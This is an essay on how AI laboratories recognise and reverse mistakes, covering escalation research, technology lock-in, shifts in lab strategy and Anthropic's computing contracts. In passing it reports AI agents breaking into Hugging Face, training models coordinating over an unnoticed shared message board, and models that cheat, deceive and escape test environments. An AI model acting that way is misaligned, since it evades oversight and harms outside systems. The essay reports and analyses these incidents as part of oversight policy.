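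In a risk assessment completed on 3 December, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, roughly one every two or three years, if nobody corrected the software. The US House transportation committee, which made the assessment public a year later, noted that even this estimate assumed 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly.

Boeing was already working on a software change, and the FAA judged that the procedure would keep the risk acceptable until the change was ready. Grounding the aircraft would have imposed immediate costs on Boeing and the airlines, while the danger seemed distant. The estimated rate of one crash every two or three years meant a chance of about one in six or seven over five months. By the same estimate, the chance that winter was even lower, because only a few hundred of the thousands of planned aircraft were in service.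 The FAA had also certified the aircraft, so grounding it would have cast doubt on the agency's earlier judgement.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after the same software activated, killing 157 people. The software change was still not ready. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and many other countries followed, but the FAA did not ground it until 13 March.

The FAA had noticed the fault, acknowledged it and quantified it. Its mistake was to rely on a partial remedy until the full one was ready. OpenAI made a similar judgement when it restarted its largest training run in August 2026. However, it had at least stopped the run while it built new safeguards, and the incident that followed was much less serious.

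### When the alarm is false

Acting on a warning can be a mistake too. In November 2024 Reuters reported that leading laboratories were getting disappointing results from ever larger models. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and since left, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Within days, Altman posted that there was no wall to further progress.

In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) plotted models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against the computing power used to train them. He fitted an S-shaped curve, anchored to two models, which levelled off near 95 per cent. Close to the top, each tenfold increase in computing power added only one or two percentage points. Shukla concluded that scale alone was no longer the path to human-like general intelligence.

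The method made this result almost inevitable. No model can score above 100 per cent, so progress on any such test must flatten as models approach the maximum, even if they are still improving quickly at things the test leaves out. An S-shaped curve also flattens by definition.

But scores on harder tests soon rose sharply. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, it reported that the best leading model scored 0.5 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under its standard conditions. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra later reached 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of problems, according to QbitAI's *The last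 high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and tests their predictions, wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

A laboratory that had abandoned language models in 2024 because of these warnings would therefore have made a serious mistake. But the warnings were partly right. Sutskever was talking about pre-training, and Shukla expected future gains to come from later training and from giving models more computing time to answer, which is largely what happened. The sensible response was to keep working on language models but shift effort from pre-training towards these other methods.

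In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. High scores in mathematics and puzzles weaken the case for an early limit, but they do not settle this broader claim, because a system could achieve them and still lack abilities that LeCun considers essential. The ARC Prize Foundation itself does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence. To take LeCun's claim seriously, a laboratory would first have to agree with him on a result that would prove one of them wrong.

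The more often critics object to sound research directions, the less a warning should change a laboratory's mind. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 out of 100 directions are wrong, and that serious critics object to 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 30 per cent of the sound ones. Critics then object to 8 wrong directions and 27 sound ones, so a direction that attracts a warning has an 8 in 35 chance of being wrong, or about 23 per cent. That is above the 5 per cent threshold at which society wanted the laboratory to change course in the earlier example, but below the 45 per cent threshold at which the laboratory would do so alone.

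A second, independent warning would raise the chance to 44 per cent, just short of the laboratory's threshold. In practice, a second warning usually raises it by less, because critics read the same papers and react to the same results.

### Disagreement inside a laboratory

People in the same laboratory can see the same evidence and disagree about whether it reveals a mistake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that he had recently become convinced that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He warned against dismissing the breach just because nobody was hurt or because it happened at one company. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet.

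In the same essay, Amodei wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. On his account, a fast pace was acceptable then and became a mistake later. Someone who had wanted a slowdown in 2023 would say he took three years to recognise the mistake. The two could agree about what to do next and still disagree about whether Anthropic had corrected an error or responded promptly to new facts.

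Researchers who agree that the danger is serious draw different conclusions from it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at around 40 per cent, but stressed that his numbers were very approximate. Thomas supported preparations for a slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, went further, arguing that it was not rational for anyone at a frontier laboratory to be making models more capable. He thought that if one person or company stopped, it would be easier for others to follow. thezvi did not yet agree with Irving, but was much less confident in that disagreement than two weeks before.

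thezvi traces most sincere disagreements about AI policy to different expectations of how fast AI will advance. This would explain why an incident rarely settles an argument inside a laboratory. Engineers who expect slow progress will see a badly isolated test environment that they have time to repair. Colleagues who expect rapid progress will see an early and relatively harmless version of something that could soon be much worse. Both groups can describe the incident accurately.

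A statement that a laboratory has "recognised" a mistake needs to specify who recognised it. A safety researcher may have recognised it in spring, her manager in summer and the chief executive in autumn, while the head of computing still does not think it is a mistake.

### Employees' warnings

Employees are often the first to see a problem. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that technical staff have less ego at stake in changing their minds than executives do, and that laboratories have to listen to them because so few people can do the work. It accepts that their power is limited, since perhaps no single employee can stop a model's release, leaders control the budgets, and when people resign over a company's direction, others with similar ideas take their place.

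OpenAI heeded its researchers' warnings about GPT-6.1 Astra but not its testers' warnings about GPT-4o. Both groups objected to a particular model before its release, but only the researchers had test results to support their warnings.

Objections to a company's whole direction have more often ended in resignations. Jan Leike, who helped to lead OpenAI's work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, left in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up his team and later that month created a board safety committee. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill all humans. Within days, Amodei published his essay on pacing, but the essay gives other reasons, and there is no evidence that the resignation prompted it.

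These few cases suggest that a specific objection backed by a test is more likely to change a company's plans than a general one. The real difference may be smaller, because a company that changes its plans after an employee complains has no reason to announce it. Resignations make news, so outsiders can count failed warnings more easily than successful ones.

An employee who is worried about a research direction can limit her concern to one model or training environment, where colleagues can check it and fix any problem, but then the wider direction goes unexamined. If she objects to the direction itself, she is asking her managers to give up far more, based on evidence they can reasonably dispute.

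### Remedies that researchers have tested

Managers can decide at the start what result would make them stop. Experiments have found that people are less likely to keep investing in a failing project when they set a minimum target beforehand and commit to changing course if the project misses it. The rule works because they write it before they have anything to defend, and later they only have to check whether the project met the target.

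Safety frameworks contain rules of this kind for dangerous abilities, and thezvi reproduces a letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders called on OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to honour theirs. Somebody at the company must still judge whether a model has reached the threshold. Laboratories rarely, if ever, publish similar rules for dropping a training method or safety technique that isn't working, though such rules would be more useful against the kind of escalation Staw studied.

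A company can also give the later decision to someone who did not make the first one. Dunegan and colleagues tested this by telling half of their participants that a predecessor had authorised the spending. They found conditional support for separating the two decisions, but none for reassuring managers that their original judgement had been sound, which had been suggested as a way to make failure less threatening.

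Newcomers can feel bound by their predecessors' commitments. Białek and colleagues describe research in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake because someone else had put time, effort and money into it. A new head of research who admires the founders, and whose staff have spent years on the old approach, may be similarly reluctant to abandon it.

Both remedies depend on accurate information reaching the person who decides. Dunegan and colleagues report that Staw and Jerry Ross had earlier recommended that companies reward honest reporting as much as success, because bad news tends to get filtered out on its way up. Dunegan's team did not test this, since that would have meant changing how a whole organisation passes on information. It may matter more than the other remedies in a laboratory with thousands of employees, where the chief executive sees only a summary of what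 the engineers know.

Outside assessors can avoid some of these problems because they did not choose the direction and can report to the lab's leaders without going through the managers whose work they are judging. Accounting researchers have found that consultants can help curb escalation, although a consultant usually examines one project and then leaves.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement in which each frontier laboratory would give a team of outside evaluators, for example from METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the laboratory was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment. They would examine the training process as well as finished models.

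Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other companies, and called on governments to require it of them. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", which endorses the idea but doesn't commit xAI to it.

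Access to training could have made a difference in the case that alarmed Amodei. According to thezvi, the models OpenAI was training had access for months to what was in effect a shared message board, and OpenAI noticed only after the attack on Hugging Face. An assessor who tested a finished model would probably have missed this. Someone with access to the training records might have found it, although OpenAI's staff had the same access and missed it for months.

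It is unclear whether any embedded team was working at either company by December 2026. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported on a review of OpenAI's internal systems, but this doesn't settle the question because they had found the weaknesses earlier in the year. The review does show how important the terms of access are, since the two groups could report the weaknesses but had not verified OpenAI's claim to have repaired them.

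The research on escalation partly supports embedding evaluators. They bring fresh judgement and a separate route for bad news, and because they stay, they can follow a problem from one model to the next. But people who share an office and a daily routine with a research team may come to share its assumptions, as the people eating the bland cake took on someone else's investment. Rotating the evaluators would reduce this risk, but the laboratory would repeatedly lose people who have learned how it works.

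In the experiments the newcomer made the decision, whereas an embedded evaluator only informs it. Amodei points to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees, but those supervisors work for an authority that can compel the bank to act. METR has no such authority over a laboratory. If its evaluators concluded that a training method was unsafe and the chief executive disagreed, they could tell the board, or the public if their agreement with the laboratory allowed it, but the training could continue in the meantime.

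## Changing the technical approach

Even if a chief executive accepts a warning and has the authority to act on it, the alternative may be years behind. By then the old approach has become entrenched, as Collingridge warned. Economists call this lock-in. It is part of a wider pattern they call path dependence, in which early choices and accidents limit what people can sensibly choose later.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

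The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the best-known account of lock-in in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He had worked out the model earlier, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, choose whichever technology benefits them more at that moment and keep it. Half of them have a natural preference for A and half for B, and nobody can predict the order in which they will arrive. Arthur's key assumption is that a technology improves as more people adopt it, because its makers learn from experience. He calls this increasing returns.

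Suppose, with invented numbers, that a buyer who prefers technology A would at first get a benefit of 10 from A and 7.5 from technology B, while a buyer who prefers B would get the reverse. Each adoption of a technology raises its benefit to the next buyer by 1.

1. While neither technology is more than two adoptions ahead, every buyer follows his or her own preference, so the lead goes up or down by one at random.
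2. Chance eventually puts one technology, say A, three ahead. A buyer who prefers B now gets half a point more from A, and chooses it.
3. A is then four ahead and more attractive still. Nobody chooses B again.

This is like tossing a coin until heads or tails is three ahead, which takes nine tosses on average but only three a quarter of the time. An observer who knows every payoff can calculate the odds that A or B will win but can't predict which one will. If the buyers who prefer A valued it 4.5 above B instead of 2.5, B would need a lead of five to win them over, and A would win five times out of eight.

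Hydroelectric power, by contrast, gets more expensive as it spreads, because engineers use the best dam sites first. When returns fall in this way, buyers turn to whichever technology is less widely used, so the effects of early accidents cancel out.

The winner can also be the worse technology. In an example from Arthur's 1989 article, the first adopter of technology A gets a payoff of 10 and the first adopter of B gets 4, but with every ten adoptions A's payoff rises by 1 and B's by 3. Everyone chooses A. If they had chosen B, its payoff after 30 adoptions would have matched A's after the same number, and after 60 it would have been 22, compared with 16 for A.

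A sponsor who knew this could pay buyers to choose B until B caught up with A. If the payments began at the start, the first ten buyers would need 6 each and the next ten 3 each, for a total of 90. The total would be higher if the sponsor waited, even if nobody else chose A during the subsidy.

| Buyers already using A | What A pays the next buyer | Subsidy needed for B to catch up |
|---|---|---|
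| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 30 | 13 | 180 |
| 60 | 16 | 300 |

If a sponsor runs out of money halfway, the effort has no lasting effect, because the next buyer goes back to A. Arthur argued similarly that small government subsidies will not revive a technology that has lost to a rival, but large ones can displace that rival.

Transformers, the network design behind today's language models, started out worse than the older convolutional networks at handling images but improved faster. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that transformers beat convolutional networks only after training on far more than the one million images in ImageNet, a standard collection. Anyone comparing the two designs on ImageNet alone would have kept the older one. Researchers gave transformers a chance on images partly because language researchers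 had already spent three years improving them for other purposes.

### Light-water reactors

Robin Cowan tested the theory on nuclear power in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). Most power reactors use ordinary water, called light water, to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Others use heavy water, or gas and graphite. Cowan reports that light water dominates the market although experts consider it inferior to other technologies. He attributes this largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early for submarines and spent heavily on developing it. By the time other designs were ready for civilian use, light water was well established.

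Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* describes how the Navy's work became a civilian industry. Admiral Hyman Rickover chose to adapt a naval reactor because it was the fastest way to get a power station. His team broke ground at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, within months, and the plant was running less than four years later. Milton Shaw, who led the team and had built his career on that design, became director of the government's reactor development division in 1964, where he helped choose the next designs.

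The Navy had chosen sensibly, since a submarine needs a compact reactor. If there was a mistake, it was using the same design in power stations, where size matters less, though at the time that looked like the quick and proven option. If Cowan is right, a country can end up with an inferior technology even if no one made an obviously bad decision.

### Liebowitz and Margolis's objection

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis reply that economists use "path dependence" for very different situations. An early choice may have lasting effects even though nothing better was available. People may also choose well on the information they have and later discover that another option would have been better. Neither is an avoidable error. An error is avoidable only if people failed to switch when somebody knew, or could have found out, that a better option was worth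 the full cost of switching.

They argue that avoidable lock-in is rare because anyone who knows of a better technology can profit from it. In the example above, a company that owned B could pay the early subsidy of 90 and recover it from later buyers. This cannot happen in Arthur's model, which assumes that nobody owns or prices either technology.

Their main evidence is the contest between two video recorder formats. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975, and RCA brought VHS to American shops in 1977. The machines were very similar, but VHS tapes could record for longer. Within months, VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States, and in mid-1979 it was doing so by more than two to one. Buyers saw which format suited them, expected others to agree, and abandoned the market leader.

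The objection also weakens the reactor case. Engineers' belief that other designs would have been better rests partly on reactors that hardly anyone built. Liebowitz and Margolis make the same point about electric cars, which might now be excellent if companies had spent a century improving them, though nobody can prove or disprove such a claim.

For AI, their argument is strongest when a research direction doesn't work. If somebody finds a cheaper route to a capable model, investors can fund it and take customers from the laboratories that missed it. A safer but slower approach offers much less profit, because its inventor can't charge all the people it would protect. A market that would replace an inefficient approach within a few years, as buyers replaced Betamax, may therefore leave a dangerous one in place for decades.

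### How chips, skills and spending favour the current approach

Computing hardware is one source of increasing returns in AI. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. One of her examples is an experiment that used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, researchers did the same task with two such cores and four graphics chips, originally designed for video games. Researchers long neglected deep learning partly because they lacked such chips.

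A lack of suitable chips can now hold back deep learning's competitors, as it once did deep learning. Hooker estimated that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years. An idea that runs badly on today's chips produces poor results, so few people will pay to build a chip for it, and without the chip its results remain poor.

Compatibility makes changing the technical approach even harder. *Path Dependence*, an article for economic historians, gives the example of a railway, which benefits more from a track gauge when more neighbouring railways use it. AI researchers benefit similarly from using the same chips and programming tools as everyone else, because other people have already found the faults and published the fixes.

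Shah and colleagues expect the current approach to last, partly for these reasons. They define it broadly, as the use of ever more computing power and data, learning and search as the ways of turning these into ability, and better algorithms to make the process more efficient. They argue that it has a large first-mover advantage over any competitor that appears soon:

- Developers have increased the computing power used in the largest training runs about fourfold a year since 2010. Between 2016 and 2024 the cost of training a leading system grew 2.4 times a year. This infrastructure is expensive to alter and would serve a different approach less well.
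- Universities and companies have trained a large workforce in the relevant skills. People with those skills are most likely to have their next good idea within the approach they know.
- While the current approach keeps delivering, research on alternatives looks riskier and slower to pay off, and leaving could strand what companies have already built.

The paper's counterargument is that companies will have a stronger reason to look for something cheaper if the cost of training keeps growing. The paper still predicts that the current approach will attract the vast majority of investment. Such predictions can help make themselves come true, since Arthur found that rational forecasts of what others will adopt can strengthen lock-in.

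Safety research also concentrates on the current approach. Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they focus on protections that developers can easily add to today's training methods. They acknowledge that other safety work could give stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. Their choice is reasonable for any one team with a deadline, but when most teams make it, the current approach gains another advantage because it is the only one with practical safeguards.

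### What could force a change

Arthur's model suggests that lock-in should loosen once competing technologies stop improving with use, because they can then share the market. For AI, this would happen if extra computing power no longer added much ability.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), also mostly from Google DeepMind, consider this possible in *From AGI to ASI*. They treat a change of paradigm as one of four routes from human-level AI to systems more capable than large organisations, alongside further scaling, large groups of AI agents and AI that improves AI. They write that progress might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but that the current approach may equally reach its natural limits by then. They don't regard a shortage of good training data as decisive, because models may be able to learn from data they generate through practice. A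 harder limit would arise if each equal step in ability needed many times more computing power than the last.

Their figures also show why a limit might be hard to recognise. They estimate that each year hardware gets 1.5 times better for the same money, spending on it grows 2.5 times and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective computing power by a little over eleven a year, which they round down to ten. If spending stopped growing, the other two would still multiply it by about 4.5 a year. Progress would slow rather than stop, and a laboratory could easily take the slowdown as a reason to raise more money instead of looking for a new approach.

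### OpenAI's move to language models

OpenAI has already left one major line of research. In its early years it was best known for its work on games and robotics. In April 2019 its agents beat the world champions at Dota 2, a complex video game, and that October it showed a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's cube. OpenAI trained both systems in simulation, using reinforcement learning. A smaller group was working on language models and published the first GPT in June 2018.

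OpenAI closed its robotics team in October 2020, as it confirmed to VentureBeat (*OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, 2021). Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, explained that progress was fastest where data was plentiful, and robotics had too little. The change came about 28 months after the first GPT. OpenAI had already opened GPT-3 to outside developers, so it had a promising alternative when it gave up robotics.

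OpenAI also had little to write off. Neither the robot hand nor the game-playing agents had paying customers. At one stage the Dota project used 128,000 processor cores and 256 graphics chips, but OpenAI was renting them from Google's cloud service and could stop.

Much of the knowledge was still useful. OpenAI had trained both the Dota agents and the robot hand with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method it had published in 2017. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company used the same method to make GPT-3 more helpful. OpenAI developed ChatGPT from that work. Researchers also moved to language models. Jakub Pachocki, who had worked on the Dota agents, became OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024.

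The Dota project also provides a rare measurement of how much time and computing power it takes to start again. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team trained its main system for ten months, altering it repeatedly. The team then trained a new system from scratch in two months with about a fifth of the computing power, and the new system won 98 per cent of its games against the original. Most of the time and computing power used on the first system had gone on finding out what worked, and the team still had that knowledge when it started again. A team that moved to an entirely different method would lose more of what it had learned.

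### The turn to reasoning models

The change from pre-training towards reinforcement learning for reasoning was even easier. OpenAI published research on rewarding correct steps in mathematical reasoning in May 2023, and in September 2024 it released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. Google followed with a reasoning model in December, the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, and xAI and Anthropic in February. These four competitors reproduced the basic idea within six months of o1-preview's release, after OpenAI had spent at least fifteen months developing it.

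AI laboratories could switch to reasoning models because these start from ordinary language models. DeepSeek kept its chips, staff and base model and added a stage of training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of this stage at $294,000. The company had earlier estimated that training the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, so the new stage added roughly 5 per cent. Neither figure includes failed experiments, salaries or the purchase of chips, and American laboratories have probably spent far more.

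The main loss was GPT-4.5, a model that relied on the older method and did not reason before answering. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest model until then, and withdrew it from its API that July. The company lost most of the value of one expensive training run, but kept the data centres and staff it had used for the run.

### Meta and Google

Meta's change was more disruptive. In April 2025 it released the first Llama 4 models, which were poorly received, and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. That June it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI group. In October it cut about 600 jobs from its existing AI teams. Meta had still not released Behemoth when the new group's first model, Muse Spark, appeared on 8 April 2026 (Axios, *Meta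 debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*, April 2026).

Over a year, Meta replaced many of the people in charge of its models and gave up the Llama name, but it continued to train large language models in its existing data centres. It also kept Muse Spark's weights private, although it had become known for publishing its models' weights. In August 2026 it released an open-weight model again, as Hindustan Times reported in *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*. Meta could reverse its release policy within months because doing so required no new science or equipment.

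Google made its largest recent change in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT. In April it merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain, where researchers had invented the transformer, and DeepMind, which was famous for systems that mastered games. In December it released its first Gemini models, which it had trained on its own line of chips, in development for years. The laboratories' earlier expertise in search and reinforcement learning later became useful for reasoning models.

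Google also shelved a major model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to United Daily News' *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* (October 2026), while continuing to release smaller models in its Flash series. On 30 September it announced a new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon. Google cancelled one product but continued the Gemini family, so the decision to shelve 3.5 Pro is weak evidence that it can abandon an approach.

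| Change | Time | Written off | Chips | Staff | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, games and robotics to language models | 28 months | Robot hand, game agents | Rented | Many moved across | Reinforcement learning reused |
| OpenAI and rivals, to reasoning models | At least 15 months for OpenAI; under 6 for rivals | Most of GPT-4.5's value | Same | Mostly the same | Same base models, new training stage |
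| Meta, Llama 4 to Muse Spark | 12 months | Behemoth, the Llama line | Same data centres | Many replaced | Still large language models |
| Google, Gemini 3.5 Pro shelved | Unclear | One planned model | No known change | No known change | Same model family |

### LeCun's departure from Meta

Zuckerberg blamed Llama 4's failure on poor execution and changed the team. LeCun, who had founded Meta's research laboratory in 2013, doubted the approach itself. He told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved with Llama 4. LeCun had already left to start his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

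LeCun wants AI to learn how the world works, mainly from video and other sensory data. His method trains a network to predict an abstract summary of what is missing from a scene, instead of every pixel. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could plan simple movements for a robot arm. So when Meta chose to concentrate on language models, it already had a research programme in LeCun's direction, with staff and results.

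For Meta, letting LeCun leave was easier than settling the argument. If he turns out to be right, Meta can license the technology, hire his researchers or try to buy his company. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect a market to escape a mistake this way, with an outsider seeing a better option and raising money to prove it. But Meta would lose time, and the people best able to explain what it had missed would work for someone else. LeCun's company also has far fewer resources than Meta, having raised about one-fourteenth of what Meta had paid for its stake in Scale AI.

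### Intel's exit from memory chips

A company can start to abandon an approach before its leaders decide to. Robert Burgelman, who studies corporate strategy, describes how this happened at Intel in *Fading Memories* (1994). Intel began making memory chips in 1968, and in 1974 it sold about 83 per cent of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Ten years later, after Japanese manufacturers had entered the market, its share was just over 1 per cent. Its leaders still thought of Intel as a memory company and did not decide to leave the business until 1985.

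By then most of Intel's factories had already switched to other products. Production planners allocated capacity by a rule that favoured the products with the highest margin per silicon wafer, and microprocessors earned more than memory. Middle managers followed the rule each month, and nobody had to admit that the company's founding business had failed. Research spending shifted more slowly because senior executives controlled it. By the mid-1980s, memory brought in only about 5 per cent of revenue but still received roughly a third of research spending.

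Andrew Grove, then Intel's president, recalled asking its chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a new boss would do if the board threw them both out. Moore answered that the new boss would get Intel out of memory chips. Grove suggested that they do it themselves. Although much of the work was already done, the exit was painful, and Intel lost $173 million in 1986. But it moved its memory engineers to microprocessors, where much of their manufacturing knowledge still applied.

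OpenAI's move to language models looks similar, since that work had grown inside the company before leaders closed the robotics team. Laboratories allocate scarce chips as Intel allocated wafers. If they favour the teams making the fastest measurable progress, computing power will shift away from a method that has stopped working, perhaps before the chief executive accepts this.

The same rule would work badly for a method that is dangerous but effective. Intel's planners moved capacity to microprocessors because microprocessors were more profitable. A safer training method that produced a weaker model would keep losing computing power to the dangerous one. Senior leaders would have to overrule the allocation process to correct that kind of error.

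### Changes within deep learning and beyond it

Laboratories have changed direction quickly within deep learning. They have added training stages, replaced teams, dropped models and moved from games to language, usually in one or two years. None of the largest laboratories has moved most of its work to an approach that doesn't depend on training neural networks.

AI laboratories' continued use of deep learning doesn't prove that they couldn't abandon it. No laboratory has yet had strong evidence that deep learning has failed, and Shah and colleagues know of no alternative, even an immature one, that comes close to competing with it. Companies may be staying with deep learning because it is the best approach available. Outsiders can't distinguish sound judgement from lock-in until a clearly better alternative appears and laboratories ignore it.

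Whether a laboratory has changed paradigm also depends on how the paradigm is defined. Shah and colleagues define the current one so broadly that it seems to include LeCun's work, since he trains neural networks on large amounts of data. Their examples of a different paradigm are systems that hardly learn at all and computer copies of human minds. Under that definition, a laboratory could abandon language models and most of its products without changing paradigm.

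Laboratories can also borrow from other approaches without switching to them. In 2024 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaGeometry, which solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It combines a language model with a program that follows fixed rules of logical deduction. Deep learning displaced such rule-based programs, but AlphaGeometry uses one for the part of the work to which it is better suited.

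How much a laboratory could keep would depend on the approach it moved to. Laboratories kept almost everything when they moved to reasoning models. If they moved to LeCun's approach, they would probably keep their chips and many of their engineers, but not their models or the products built on them. If they moved to an approach outside deep learning, they might keep little beyond their buildings and electricity supply, and they would still owe money under their computing contracts. AI systems that write much of a laboratory's code could also make it harder to change approach, if they are better at improving methods they have seen before than at developing new ones.

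Alternatives meant to be safer start with far less money than the approach they would replace. In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. In Arthur's terms, the money will have a lasting effect only if it develops the work far enough for others to adopt it without a subsidy. It could also be a cheap way to keep an alternative available, because an approach with a working team and some results is easier to expand in an emergency than one that has only been proposed.

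Even a well-funded alternative would begin with a disadvantage in safety. Shah and colleagues write that if another paradigm replaced the current one, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach. Laboratories know something about how today's models cheat, deceive and break out of test environments because they have seen it happen. A new kind of system might be safer in principle, but in its first years nobody would know how it tends to fail.

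## Computing contracts and investors' expectations

A laboratory that finds a better method may still owe money for computing power it ordered for the old one. The best evidence of such debts is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic has signed many computing commitments, which are contracts to pay for capacity over years, often whether or not the buyer uses it.

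### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

The October filing left the total blank, so reporters added up the deals. A Wall Street Journal article that thezvi quotes put Anthropic's cloud agreements at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of it non-cancellable. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) also counted equipment leases and chips due for delivery as late as 2031, and reached roughly $800 billion. Anthropic published the total on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports it as $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.

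Not all of these commitments are debt. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that the reporters' totals mix fixed minimums with spending that may never happen. The contracts also differ in how easily Anthropic can leave them. The table lists the largest contracts, using Tom's Hardware's summary of the October filing for all except Google's, for which it uses the higher figure from November.

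| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Early exit for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases on Google-designed chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five years per lease | Only after a default |
| Google | About $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
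| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | In limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Mostly if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined minimum of $276 billion, however much it uses their services. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic must pay Amazon the difference if it uses less than the contract's minimum. If it had used only $90 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would still have to pay the remaining $20 billion. With the Broadcom leases, Anthropic's firmest obligations come to about $437 billion, roughly half of its total obligations.

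These sums rose during the autumn. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters report from 29 September carried by CNA and based on an earlier confidential draft, listed $111.1 billion for Google and $31.4 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic was adding to its computing commitments around the time Amodei was calling for slower progress. He could reasonably reply that the extra chips will also serve customers and safety researchers. But a company that expected to slow down for long would have good reason to keep more of its contracts short.

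The flexibility of short contracts costs money, as Croy objected, and Anthropic's third-quarter results give a rough idea of how much. Anthropic spent $5 billion that quarter on computing power rented at short notice, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year contracts. It gave this as the main reason for an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before.

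The SpaceXAI deal is the easiest contract for Anthropic to leave, but its drawback is that Anthropic could also lose it most easily, since SpaceXAI trains the competing Grok models and can give notice too. The deal began in May 2026 at $1.25 billion a month, and either side could end it on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's share-offering filing, quoted in Willison (2026). By October the two companies had enlarged it to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, which Anthropic expected to reach in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

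### Fixed bills and revenue that depends on use

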